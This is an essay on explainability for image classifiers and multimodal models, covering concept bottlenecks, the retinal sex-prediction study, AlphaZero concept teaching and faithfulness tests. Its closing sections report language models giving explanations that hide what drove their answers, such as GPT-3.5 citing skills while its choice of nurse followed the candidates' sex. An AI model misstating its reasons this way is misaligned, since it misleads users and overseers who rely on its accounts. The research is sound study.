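The bumble bee rule wins with 74% of the total, so FLUENT's explanation is that the bee has no dense hair, which contradicts the predictor. If the predictor's false alarm rate were 5% instead of 20%, the bumble bee rule would score 0.027 and the hairy leg rule would win. FLUENT would then show the label "bumble bee" with the rule for a different bee.

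To help people who don't know the terms, FLUENT highlights the patch of the photograph that matters most to each concept the rule requires. If a concept must be absent, FLUENT highlights it in a similar photograph of a bee that has it. A beginner who has never noticed dense leg hair can then see what to look for, much as the chick sexing novices could from their sheet.

#### What such an explanation is worth

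Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. FLUENT could still report fuzzy bodies and hairy legs if the classifier labelled bees by the flowers they sat on, so its explanation justifies the label, as the entomologist's does.

FLUENT's explanation is still better than a justification copied from a textbook, because FLUENT checks the concepts against the photograph. But the bee results give little support to the idea that a disagreement between the rule and the label could warn the user that something is wrong. For all 12 networks tested on 600 photographs, the label was right more often than the class implied by the rule, by between 1.5 and 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, the label was right for 99.7% of the photographs and the rule for 85.8%, or about 2 wrong labels and 85 wrong rules. At least 83 disagreements would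 therefore have been false alarms, and at most 2 could have exposed a wrong label. The average confidence of those rules was 97%.

FLUENT did much better on artificial pictures, whose classes the researchers had defined by the rules. One weak network labelled only 39.0% of these correctly, while the rules gave the right class 85.3% of the time. Rules can make up for a poor classifier when they define the classes and the concepts are easy to see. Real bees don't always meet these conditions. Under the rules, every sweat bee has pollen on its legs, but a bee that has just left the nest may carry none, and the legs are often out of sight.

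Even the bee figures should be read with caution. All 600 test photographs were also among those used to measure the classifier's error rates. The researchers assigned the same concepts to every bee in a group, without checking which ones were visible in each photograph. They have not yet tested whether FLUENT helps people learn to recognise bees, which is probably its most promising use.

### An explanation of the skill, or a substitute for it?

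There is a good case that forcing a classifier to use named concepts replaces the original network's skill instead of explaining it. A bottleneck model is a new classifier with its own weights and mistakes, and its concepts may differ from those of the network it replaces. Koh and colleagues tried to recover the 112 bird concepts from the activations of their ordinary network, using weighted sums much like those behind TCAV. They got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent bottleneck. The ordinary network named more species correctly even though its activations represented the concepts less clearly, so it probably relied partly on information other than these concepts.

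People may also rely on something other than named concepts. A birdwatcher who learned to check a field guide's list of features, instead of judging by a bird's overall look and movement, might become easier to understand but worse at naming distant birds.

The bottleneck also makes only part of the skill explicit. When Margeloiu and colleagues computed the knee grade from the true values of all ten concepts, the error was 0.16. When they used concepts predicted from the X-ray, it was at least 0.42. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in seeing whether a joint is narrow or a bone has a spur, and the bottleneck does not explain how to do that.

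A defender can reply that a patient wants to know why she received this diagnosis, not how some other classifier would have reached it. If a bottleneck model made the diagnosis and doesn't leak, its concepts are part of the reason. Rudin's argument for interpretable models depends on this point, and doesn't require the model to imitate anyone. Doctors define the grade of knee arthritis by the same concepts the model uses, so an accurate model that ignored bone spurs would be harder to defend than one that used them.

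After reading Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet, novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professional chick sexers, which suggests that both groups were using the same cue. Similarly, if a bottleneck model and an ordinary network fail on the same photographs, the named concepts may well describe what the ordinary network responds to. Similar accuracy is not enough to show this, because two classifiers can each get a fifth of the birds wrong without making any of the same mistakes.

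## Features people have no words for, and how they learn to see them

A concept bottleneck model can use only the concepts it was given. An ordinary network has no such limit, so it may classify pictures by a feature that people have no word for. How well anyone can explain its answer then depends on why the word is missing.

People may easily see a cue that they have never needed to name, such as the exact way a dark band narrows across a butterfly's wing. In that case, pointing at it is enough. Other cues are in plain view, but people overlook them until they have some training, as novices overlook the bead on a day-old chick. Human vision cannot register some cues at all, however long a person practises.

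### Cues that the eye cannot register

A network calculates with exact numbers, so it can respond to a difference of one brightness level in 255, which nobody would notice, and add up such differences over thousands of pixels. Many of these cues are high-frequency patterns, in which brightness rises and falls within a pixel or two. People see them as an even tone or faint noise.

Some faint patterns are accidents of equipment, like those from the earlier scanner that brightens every tenth pixel, but others carry real information about what is in a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one very slightly so that an existing network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the true one. A photograph that still looked like a dog might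 be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs labelled 63.3% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible animals had no connection with the labels, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

An engineer can describe some of these cues in words and check them with a computer. She can also exaggerate a pattern until people can see it, but that doesn't help a doctor who has only the original scan.

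One proposal is therefore to stop the network from using such cues in the first place. Blurring every picture removes fine patterns but also fine detail that people can see. The better-known method is adversarial training, which chooses the weights w to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training pictures:

max L(f(x + δ; w), y), where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, x is a picture, y is its label, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each picture, a program searches for the change δ that increases L the most without altering any pixel by more than ε. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite the change. If ε is two brightness levels, the program can add the scanner's pattern to a healthy patient's scan or erase it from a pneumonia patient's scan. The pattern then no longer predicts the label, so the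 network has to rely on something else.

Training this way usually lowers accuracy. Some of the same researchers trained a ResNet-50 with a limit on the total change to each picture, and it was 57.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training also takes longer, because the program has to search for a damaging change at every step.

The limit ε also measures the size of a change, not whether people can see it. It may remove faint shading that a trained person could use, while leaving a flower in the background. Removing the scanner's pattern would help, since it is unrelated to the patient's lungs. But if the pattern were an early sign of disease, removing it would make the model easier to explain and worse for patients.

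### What networks saw in the retina

Doctors examine the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light, by photographing it through the pupil. The photograph shows the blood vessels, the pale optic disc where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Doctors knew of no way to tell from such a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could tell almost perfectly after training on nearly 1.8 million images.

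Researchers usually use AUC to measure how well a network predicts sex from retinal photographs. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's eye than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and Poplin's network reached 0.97. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network trained on 84,743 photographs reached 0.93 and correctly classified 78.6% of 252 photographs from a separate eye clinic.

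In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find differences that a network might use to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and to teach them to doctors. Doctors don't need a photograph to learn a patient's sex, but the researchers chose this task because medical collections nearly always record sex and because the doctors wouldn't already know how to do it.

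#### From heatmaps to measurements

They first trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on photographs of healthy eyes, mirroring the right eyes so the same anatomy always appeared in the same place. With only 3,306 training pictures, the network reached an AUC of 0.658 on new photographs from a public collection and 0.728 on photographs from Vancouver General Hospital. A second network, trained with shuffled labels, did no better than guessing.

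In the next phase, which they call inspiration, the researchers looked at pictures of the network's workings and wrote down guesses. The heatmaps mostly marked the optic disc and the blood vessels. They also used feature visualisation, which alters a photograph step by step to raise the score for a class. Raising the "male" score added thick tubes that looked like vessels and sharpened the edge of the disc, while raising the "female" score made the disc fade. From these pictures they derived 14 guesses specific enough to measure, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

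The heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the random-weights test described earlier, so they were weak evidence about the network. But Delavari and colleagues used them only as a source of ideas. At worst, a misleading heatmap would have led them to a guess that failed when they measured it.

In the exploration phase, they measured the vessels and discs in 100 photographs not used in training. By their count, nine of the 14 guesses held up. In the verification phase, they retested nine differences on 400 more photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five passed. The table shows those five and two that failed. The effect size is the difference between the men's and women's averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

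| Measurement | Men (400 photographs) | Women (400 photographs) | Effect size, first 100 | Effect size, next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel junctions | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
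| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect was smaller in the second set of photographs, and the difference in overall vessel coverage, which had looked substantial in the first set, disappeared. The differences in vessel length and in coverage near the temple were only just significant, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The analysis also treated the two eyes of a single patient as unrelated when some patients had contributed both, so these two differences are less certain than the others.

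#### Training the doctors

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then took part in an experiment. In each trial they saw a man's eye beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They first judged 100 pairs without feedback. They then trained for about 15 minutes, watching a short presentation on the differences and practising on 50 pairs with feedback, and judged 100 pairs again.

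| Group | Before training | During practice, with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so neither group could do the task at first. Both could do it moderately well afterwards. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the chick-sexing experiment and suggest that the difficulty lies in finding the rule rather than applying it.

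AUC measures how often the network would choose correctly between a man's eye and a woman's, so its scores are roughly comparable to people's. The trained people's 66% is close to the network's 0.658 on the public photographs and lower than its 0.728 on the hospital's. The researchers take this to mean that people could have learned everything the network had to offer, but equal scores alone don't show that.

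The stated differences may also not explain the whole gain. If the junction counts follow bell curves, a person who counted perfectly and always chose the eye with more junctions would be right about 58% of the time. Adding vessel coverage near the temple and brightness around the disc would raise this to about 62%, if the three were unrelated. People did better than that, perhaps because the practice pairs taught them something that wasn't in the presentation, or because the test pairs were clearer than average. A group that practised with feedback but never heard the rules would have helped to settle this, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't report a later test of how long the skill lasts.

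More important for explaining classifiers, the five differences describe eyes, and nobody erased a vessel junction or lightened the area around the disc to see whether the network's score changed. The network may use these differences, something related to them, or something else in the same places. This network was also weak, and most of what lets a better one reach 0.97 remains unexplained. Some of it may lie in the macula, the region around the fovea, which did not emerge as a theme in the inspiration phase. In the study of 84,743 photographs, accuracy on patients from outside the collection was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea.

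The same group's later paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), addresses a question with more medical use, whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. It uses 2,967 photographs matched for age, ethnicity and severity. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) argues more broadly for "learning from the learners", in which scientists combine explanation methods with causal reasoning to find mechanisms that a model has learned. The retinal study illustrates why causal reasoning matters, since explanation methods alone would have left the doctors with 14 guesses, most of them wrong or unproven.

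### Teaching by highlighting

The presentation to the ophthalmologists used ordinary words such as "darker". In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught people without describing any cue in words. Their learners saw a picture, guessed its class, and then saw the right answer. Some also saw a heatmap that flashed on and off over the picture every half second, marking the regions that a network associated with that class. On a queen butterfly, for example, it marked the white spots on the wings.

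The researchers recruited about 40 people online for each teaching method and each set of pictures. One set had five species of butterfly, another had scans of healthy and diseased retinas in three classes, and the last had three handwritten Chinese characters. Everyone studied 20 pictures and then classified 20 new ones with no heatmaps or feedback.

Two of the four methods chose the teaching pictures at random. The other two chose them with the help of a simple model of a learner. She holds one rule at a time and keeps it until a picture contradicts it, then switches to another. Rules that have been wrong become less likely choices. A rule that gave the score h(x) to a picture whose true label is y, either 1 or −1, and got it wrong has its weight multiplied by

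1 / (1 + exp(−αh(x)y))

The experiments set α to 0.5. At that value, a rule that scored a picture 4 when the label was −1 keeps about 12% of its weight, while a slightly wrong rule, with a score of 0.4, keeps 45%. A program picks the pictures that should leave this imaginary learner with the fewest mistakes. The older version, STRICT, uses only labels. The new version, EXPLAIN, adds heatmaps and prefers typical pictures whose heatmaps are compact and easy to read.

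| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random pictures with heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The two random methods differ only in whether they include heatmaps, so comparing them is the fairest test of the heatmaps. Heatmaps added more than 11 points for the scans and the characters but only 2 for the butterflies, and with about 40 people in each group, the 2-point difference could easily be chance. Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that the scans are well aligned and have no confusing background, which made the heatmaps precise. Wild butterflies may face any direction in photographs.

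EXPLAIN was the worst method for the Chinese characters. The fourth picture it chose was an unusual example of the character for "grass", and nearly everyone got it wrong. Learners taught with this sequence later did badly on that character. The program had judged how alike the pictures were from a network's activations, which evidently did not match people's judgments. When the researchers rebuilt the similarity measure from people's own groupings of the characters, and rated the heatmaps by hand, the score rose to 65.4%, the best for that set.

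A heatmap can therefore teach people to make a distinction they could not make before, and the picture it is attached to also matters. This does not contradict the earlier fox experiment, in which heatmaps did not help people predict a classifier's labels, because that task required people to learn how a network that was often wrong labelled images. Here the heatmaps always supported the true label, and people were tested on recognising the disease or the butterfly.

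### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess makes a cleaner test of whether people can learn what a network knows, because the best programs play better than anyone alive. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Earlier researchers had found signs of familiar ideas in chess programs' activations, such as how safe the king is. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have:

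1. A program compares the activations for the line of play AlphaZero prefers with those for a worse line. It searches for a concept vector along which the preferred line scores higher, using as few activations as possible.
2. To check that the concept is teachable, the researchers train a weaker AI player on positions that show it strongly. They keep the concept if the weaker player then does better on new positions of the same kind.
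3. To check that it is new, they compare it with human games and discard it if those games already contain the information.
4. They turn the remaining concepts into puzzles, each with AlphaZero's solution.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them, because nobody had a description to give. All four solved more puzzles after studying the solutions than before.

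Since the correct answer was AlphaZero's own move, the test measured how well people could predict the model, which the retinal and butterfly experiments did not. But only four players took part. If nobody had learned anything and each player was as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. The later puzzles might also have been easier, or the players might have got used to these unusual puzzles. To rule this out, researchers would need players of similar strength to solve the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and few people play at world champion level.

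Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It makes it plausible that people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned through examples alone. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be passed on this way, or whether ordinary club players could learn it. The players in the study may also have learned a rule that only overlaps with the concept vector. The two are hard to compare because there is no description of either.

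### New words for machine concepts

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the move was based on a general idea that people still don't understand. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts instead of using existing ones.

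Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words partly because familiar names hide differences between machine and human concepts. In 2017 researchers found an activation in a language model that rose and fell with how positive a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a name like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined. The same advice would have suited the feature labelled "Despair" that responded to spilled pills and a frowning face. They also want words because people can combine them. For example, someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" without a new explanation.

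Their demonstration uses Gemma, a language model. They add a new word to its vocabulary, with a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They train only those numbers, on pairs of better and worse replies to requests that contain the word. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of the words convey human ideas to the model. One makes Gemma keep to a requested length, and the other makes its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answers 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Its guesses vary much more when the prompt includes the second word.

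The remaining word, "good-M", is meant to convey a concept from the machine to people, which is the direction that matters for explanation. The researchers had Gemma write several replies to each request and score them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. When they asked for replies that were "extremely good-M", Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M". The replies gave some idea of what the word meant. The printed example of an "extremely good-M" reply is a recipe in effusive language, and the example of an "extremely not good-M" reply is a refusal to help. But the researchers interpreted the replies themselves, and no one else tried to learn the word. None of the experiments involved pictures.

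Hewitt and colleagues argue that a system that surpasses people will hold more ideas that people lack. They are replying to those who expect the gap to close without new words because larger models keep becoming more like us. Others want a complete map of a network's circuits, with no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues respond that biologists have mapped every nerve connection in a small worm and still do not understand its behaviour from the map.

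Hewitt and colleagues' answer to a third objection, that existing words are enough, is weaker. They grant that people could probably describe any concept at length, but object that long descriptions are clumsy. This supports new words only as a convenience, which is less than the title of their paper claims. In the retinal study, existing words such as "more branches" and "darker around the disc" described new facts, and doctors learned them in 15 minutes. The grandmasters, whom they cite as evidence that people can learn machine concepts, improved without any words.

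People also have to be taught what a new word means. If a researcher calls a feature of a skin-cancer network "blick", a dermatologist knows only that it isn't something she already has a name for. She learns its meaning from examples, and if she cannot see what they have in common, the word is just a label on a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues partly accept this. They say a new word succeeds only if the people who are to learn it can grasp the concept, and that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. The word becomes useful once dermatologists have learned to see the feature, because they can then discuss a patient without going back to the examples.

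### Is it better to be teachable or sayable?

Perhaps an explanation should be judged by whether people can learn from it, not by whether anyone can put it into words. A fluent sentence is easy to produce and may be false, as when people defended faces they had not chosen. A skill is harder to fake, because people who can apply what they learned to new pictures have picked up a real pattern.

What people learn from practice depends on which answers the experimenter counts as correct. The ophthalmologists were scored against the patient's true sex, so their success shows that the differences exist in eyes, but not what the network uses. In the grandmasters' test, the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. To test an explanation of a classifier in the same way, researchers would have to run a simulatability test in which people learn from practice instead of a description.

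A feature can also meet either standard without meeting the other. AlphaZero's concepts seem to be teachable, at least to world champions, though nobody has said what they are. The scanner's pattern can be fully described, and the description is useful to an engineer, but no amount of practice would let a radiologist see the pattern.

People also need words for a feature so that they can explain it, dispute it and test it. Suppose a dermatologist learns from 500 examples to predict a network's diagnoses but can't say how she does it. Nobody can then inspect her reasons or the network's. If the examples all share a fault, such as surgical ink beside the moles, she may learn to rely on it too. She can't tell a patient why the network called a mole malignant, and a colleague who disagrees has no stated reason to dispute. The retinal researchers wrote down that men's optic discs were larger,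 so they could measure the discs in 400 more photographs, and they found that the difference did not hold up.

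## Reasons written in sentences

The sentence "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest" claims that the bird in the picture has a red crest, that red crests distinguish cardinals from similar birds, and that the crest led the classifier to its label. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at the picture and the second by consulting a field guide. Checking the third requires knowing how the program that wrote the sentence is connected to the computation that produced the label.

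### A generator trained on people's descriptions

The system in *Generating Visual Explanations*, which wrote the justifications about red eyes mentioned earlier, has two parts. A classifier names the species, with 84% accuracy on 200 kinds of bird. A text generator then receives the label and 8,192 activations from the classifier's next-to-last layer, and writes a sentence one word at a time. The generator learned from bird photographs, each paired with five sentences. The people who wrote those sentences described the birds without being asked to explain how to identify the species.

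A generator that only imitated such sentences would often write something like "a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species. The researchers therefore trained it to make this total as small as possible:

−Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀ … wₜ, I, C) − λ E[p(C | s)]

Here I is the picture, C is the species, and the w's are the words a person wrote. The first part falls as the generator assigns those words a higher probability. In the second part, s is a sentence written by the generator, and p(C | s) is the probability that another program assigns to the correct species when given only that sentence. E is the average over such sentences, and λ sets the weight of this reward. Training therefore favours "red eye" for a bronzed cowbird, because few other birds have red eyes.

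Two experienced birdwatchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 pictures. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 3 would mean no preference. A version that received only the label, not the picture, came second with 2.92. A sentence can apparently satisfy an expert fairly well by describing a typical bird with that label.

The generator can also follow the label instead of the picture. When the researchers supplied a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, the generator mentioned colours that the swallow didn't have. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a check for such errors, in which a separately trained program looks in the picture for what each phrase describes, such as a "red crest". This makes the sentence more likely to fit the bird, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on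 those features.

The generator's sentences are not tied to how the classifier chooses a label. If we changed the classifier's final weights so that "cardinal" depended mostly on the bushes, while every label stayed the same, the generator would receive the same activations and labels as before, so it would still write about red crests.

### A sentence built from the classifier's filters

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from measurements of the classifier instead. Their pipeline explains an ordinary convolutional network as follows:

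1. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the class score and estimates how much each filter contributed. The program keeps the top ten.
2. A captioning program, MILAN, looks at the training pictures that activate each filter most and writes a short phrase for what they have in common.
3. The program divides the picture into nine regions and records where each filter was active.
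4. GPT-4, a language model, turns the list into readable text.

For a photograph that the network labelled "lakeside", the text mentions water in the lower half, "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom left. This text would change if the final weights changed so that other filters mattered more.

To test the explanations, people covered the parts of each picture that the text mentioned. In another test, they read the text and chose up to five filters from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the researchers switched those filters off. The table shows how often the label changed. The comparison systems were an image-captioning program and NLX-GPT, which writes explanations for answers about pictures.

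| Source of the explanation | Parts of the picture covered | Filters switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning program | 50% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 19% |
| Pipeline | 88% | 66% |

The filter test favours the pipeline, because GPT-4 wrote its text from the same phrases that people chose among. The test still shows that the text preserved information about filters that mattered. But the text did not give the whole explanation, since the label changed for 66% of the pictures when people kept only the parts it mentioned and covered everything else.

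Each step can make the explanation less faithful to the network. The relevance method may pick the wrong filters, or MILAN may misname a filter, as happened with the "Despair" feature that responded to pills and a frown. GPT-4 can also invent information. Five raters who compared its texts with the lists found inventions in 8% and omissions in 44%, though it had been told to summarize. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not completely faithful. They tested the method on only one network, which classified just 41.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

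### One model that answers and explains

A multimodal model needs no separate generator. It writes a label and a reason with the same weights, one piece of a word at a time, and computes each piece from the picture and everything written so far. The reason can therefore influence the label only if the model writes the reason first, making it part of the input from which the label is computed. But the picture is still part of that input, so the model can write about the crest and then choose the label based on the bushes, much as a concept bottleneck model with a direct connection from the picture can bypass its concepts.

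Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, examined what happens when such models have to explain as well as classify. They gave four models one or five example pictures from each of two to four classes, then a new picture to label. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects. The models had to write explanations in increasingly formal ways, the strictest of which used description logic, a language in which a program can check whether a conclusion follows from definitions and facts.

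Another language model, a version of GPT-5, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The table shows accuracy and two of those scores. Each of the three middle accuracies is an average across the four models.

| What the model wrote besides the label | Accuracy | Names features that distinguish the class | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.8% | – | – |
| A short explanation in sentences | 93.6% | 3.69 | 4.84 |
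| A list of the visible features needed | 93.1% | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features, if-then rules and the rule that fits best | 92.3% | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Definitions and facts in description logic | 90.1% | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but scores fell by only 0.2 percentage points when the reasons were written in ordinary sentences. Most of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three together fell by less than one point. The results are better evidence that formal logic lowers some models' scores than that giving reasons does.

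The other seven scores measured whether the explanation mentioned everything salient, invented nothing, counted correctly, was readable, brief and specific, and followed the instructions. Three researchers also scored 192 of the answers, and their average scores correlated with the language model's at above 0.60 for six of the nine qualities.

None of the nine scores measures faithfulness, because nobody changed the picture or the model to see what the label depended on. Naming distinguishing features was the quality most consistently associated with a correct label, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal kinds of explanation. But the scoring model was given both the picture and the chosen label. If the label was wrong, the picture contained no true distinguishing features for the explanation to name. So the association could arise even if the explanations had nothing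 to do with how the models chose their labels.

A correct label can also come with a false reason. In preliminary experiments, a model named a flower correctly but got the number of petals wrong. Someone who can see the flower can catch the error by counting the petals. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who cannot see the image, such as blind people who use a multimodal model to learn about their surroundings. In its example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and the shadows. Someone who cannot see the photograph cannot tell that anything is wrong.

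### Removing what the reason mentions, or leaves out

A researcher can test whether a cited crest mattered by editing it out of the image and asking the model again. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this test. Its program picks out the visible things a model cites, alters them with an image generator, and checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. The paper reports substantial gaps in faithfulness for several models on 120 questions about pictures.

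Starting from the explanation can reveal a cited crest that had no effect. It won't reveal the influence of bushes that the explanation never mentions. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) therefore removes an object chosen without regard to the explanation. It then measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − p′ₖ|

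Here pₖ is the probability of answer k for the original picture, and p′ₖ is its probability after the edit. Suppose a model gives "hiking" 0.7, "shopping" 0.2 and "swimming" 0.1 for a picture of a man with a backpack, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 once the backpack is gone. The shift is half of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention objects with large shifts more often than objects with small ones, so the test's score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object.

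A simpler score is too lenient because it counts a failure only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation omits that object. If removing objects changes five answers in 100, a model whose explanations never mention any of the objects still scores 95%.

The researchers tested eight openly available models on more than 5,000 pairs of pictures. The models' explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned one whose removal had made little difference. Editing software can leave traces that affect a model's answer, but running pictures through the same software without removing anything produced smaller shifts.

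Explanations written after the answer tracked the shifts better than those written before it. Although only the earlier ones could have influenced the answer, an explanation can accurately describe a process without being part of it, as a good heatmap does. Reasoning written beforehand may also describe much of the scene, mentioning objects whether or not they affect the answer.

### Reasons for calling a picture persuasive

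In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked four small multimodal models to label pictures, each paired with a message such as "Make coffee at home", as persuasive or unpersuasive. Even people would have trouble giving the one correct reason for such a judgment. Four people had rated how persuasive each picture was, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

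Writing a reason first made three of the four models less accurate, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The models often took a shortcut. For the coffee message, one called a picture of a well-equipped kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine. The machine was in the picture and relevant to the message, but it wasn't enough to persuade the raters.

Lee and colleagues then trained the models on reasons written by larger models. Accuracy, averaged over the two labels, rose to between 72.5% and 75.7%, about the same as after training on labels alone. The larger models had received the correct label before writing their reasons, so the smaller ones were learning from justifications of a known answer.

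The researchers tested the resulting reasons in three ways. A language model judged whether the picture supported the reason, and another judged whether the label followed from it. For the remaining test, a program edited the picture to weaken the evidence that the reason cited, and computed

Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

where ŷ is the label the model chose, m is the message, and I and I′ are the pictures before and after editing. A reason passed if Δ was above zero, meaning that the model became less confident in its label.

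The trained models' reasons fitted the pictures more often than the untrained models' (79.3% against 61.5%) and agreed with the labels about nine percentage points more often. But weakening the cited evidence was less likely to reduce the trained models' confidence. Lee and colleagues suggest that the smaller models learned to cite the many minor details in the larger models' reasons, even though their own decisions did not depend on those details. Readers would probably prefer the trained models' reasons, because the improvements were in qualities they can see.

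The editing test is rough because it counts even a tiny loss of confidence as a pass, and people judged that only 74.9% of the edits had made the picture either more persuasive or less persuasive, as intended.

### Can a reason be incomplete and still help?

Some of the strongest evidence against self-explanations comes from tasks without pictures, where researchers can change one fact and leave the rest of the text the same. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never sex.

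Matton and colleagues measured how much each fact affected a model's answers and how often its explanations cited that fact. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation between the two was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. In one question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

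Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a simulatability test. An observer sees a model's answer about, say, one patient's heart disease, then predicts its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

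If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

These results are compatible with the nurse experiment. An explanation that cites skills and age may help an observer predict what happens when the candidates' skills change, but mislead her when their sexes change. Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In a moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let the car continue because it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk, it chose to swerve.

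The gain may also depend less on the models' self-knowledge than it seems to. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from totals of 30 to 36%. Models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but most of the gain came from content that another capable model could also have written. The observers were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

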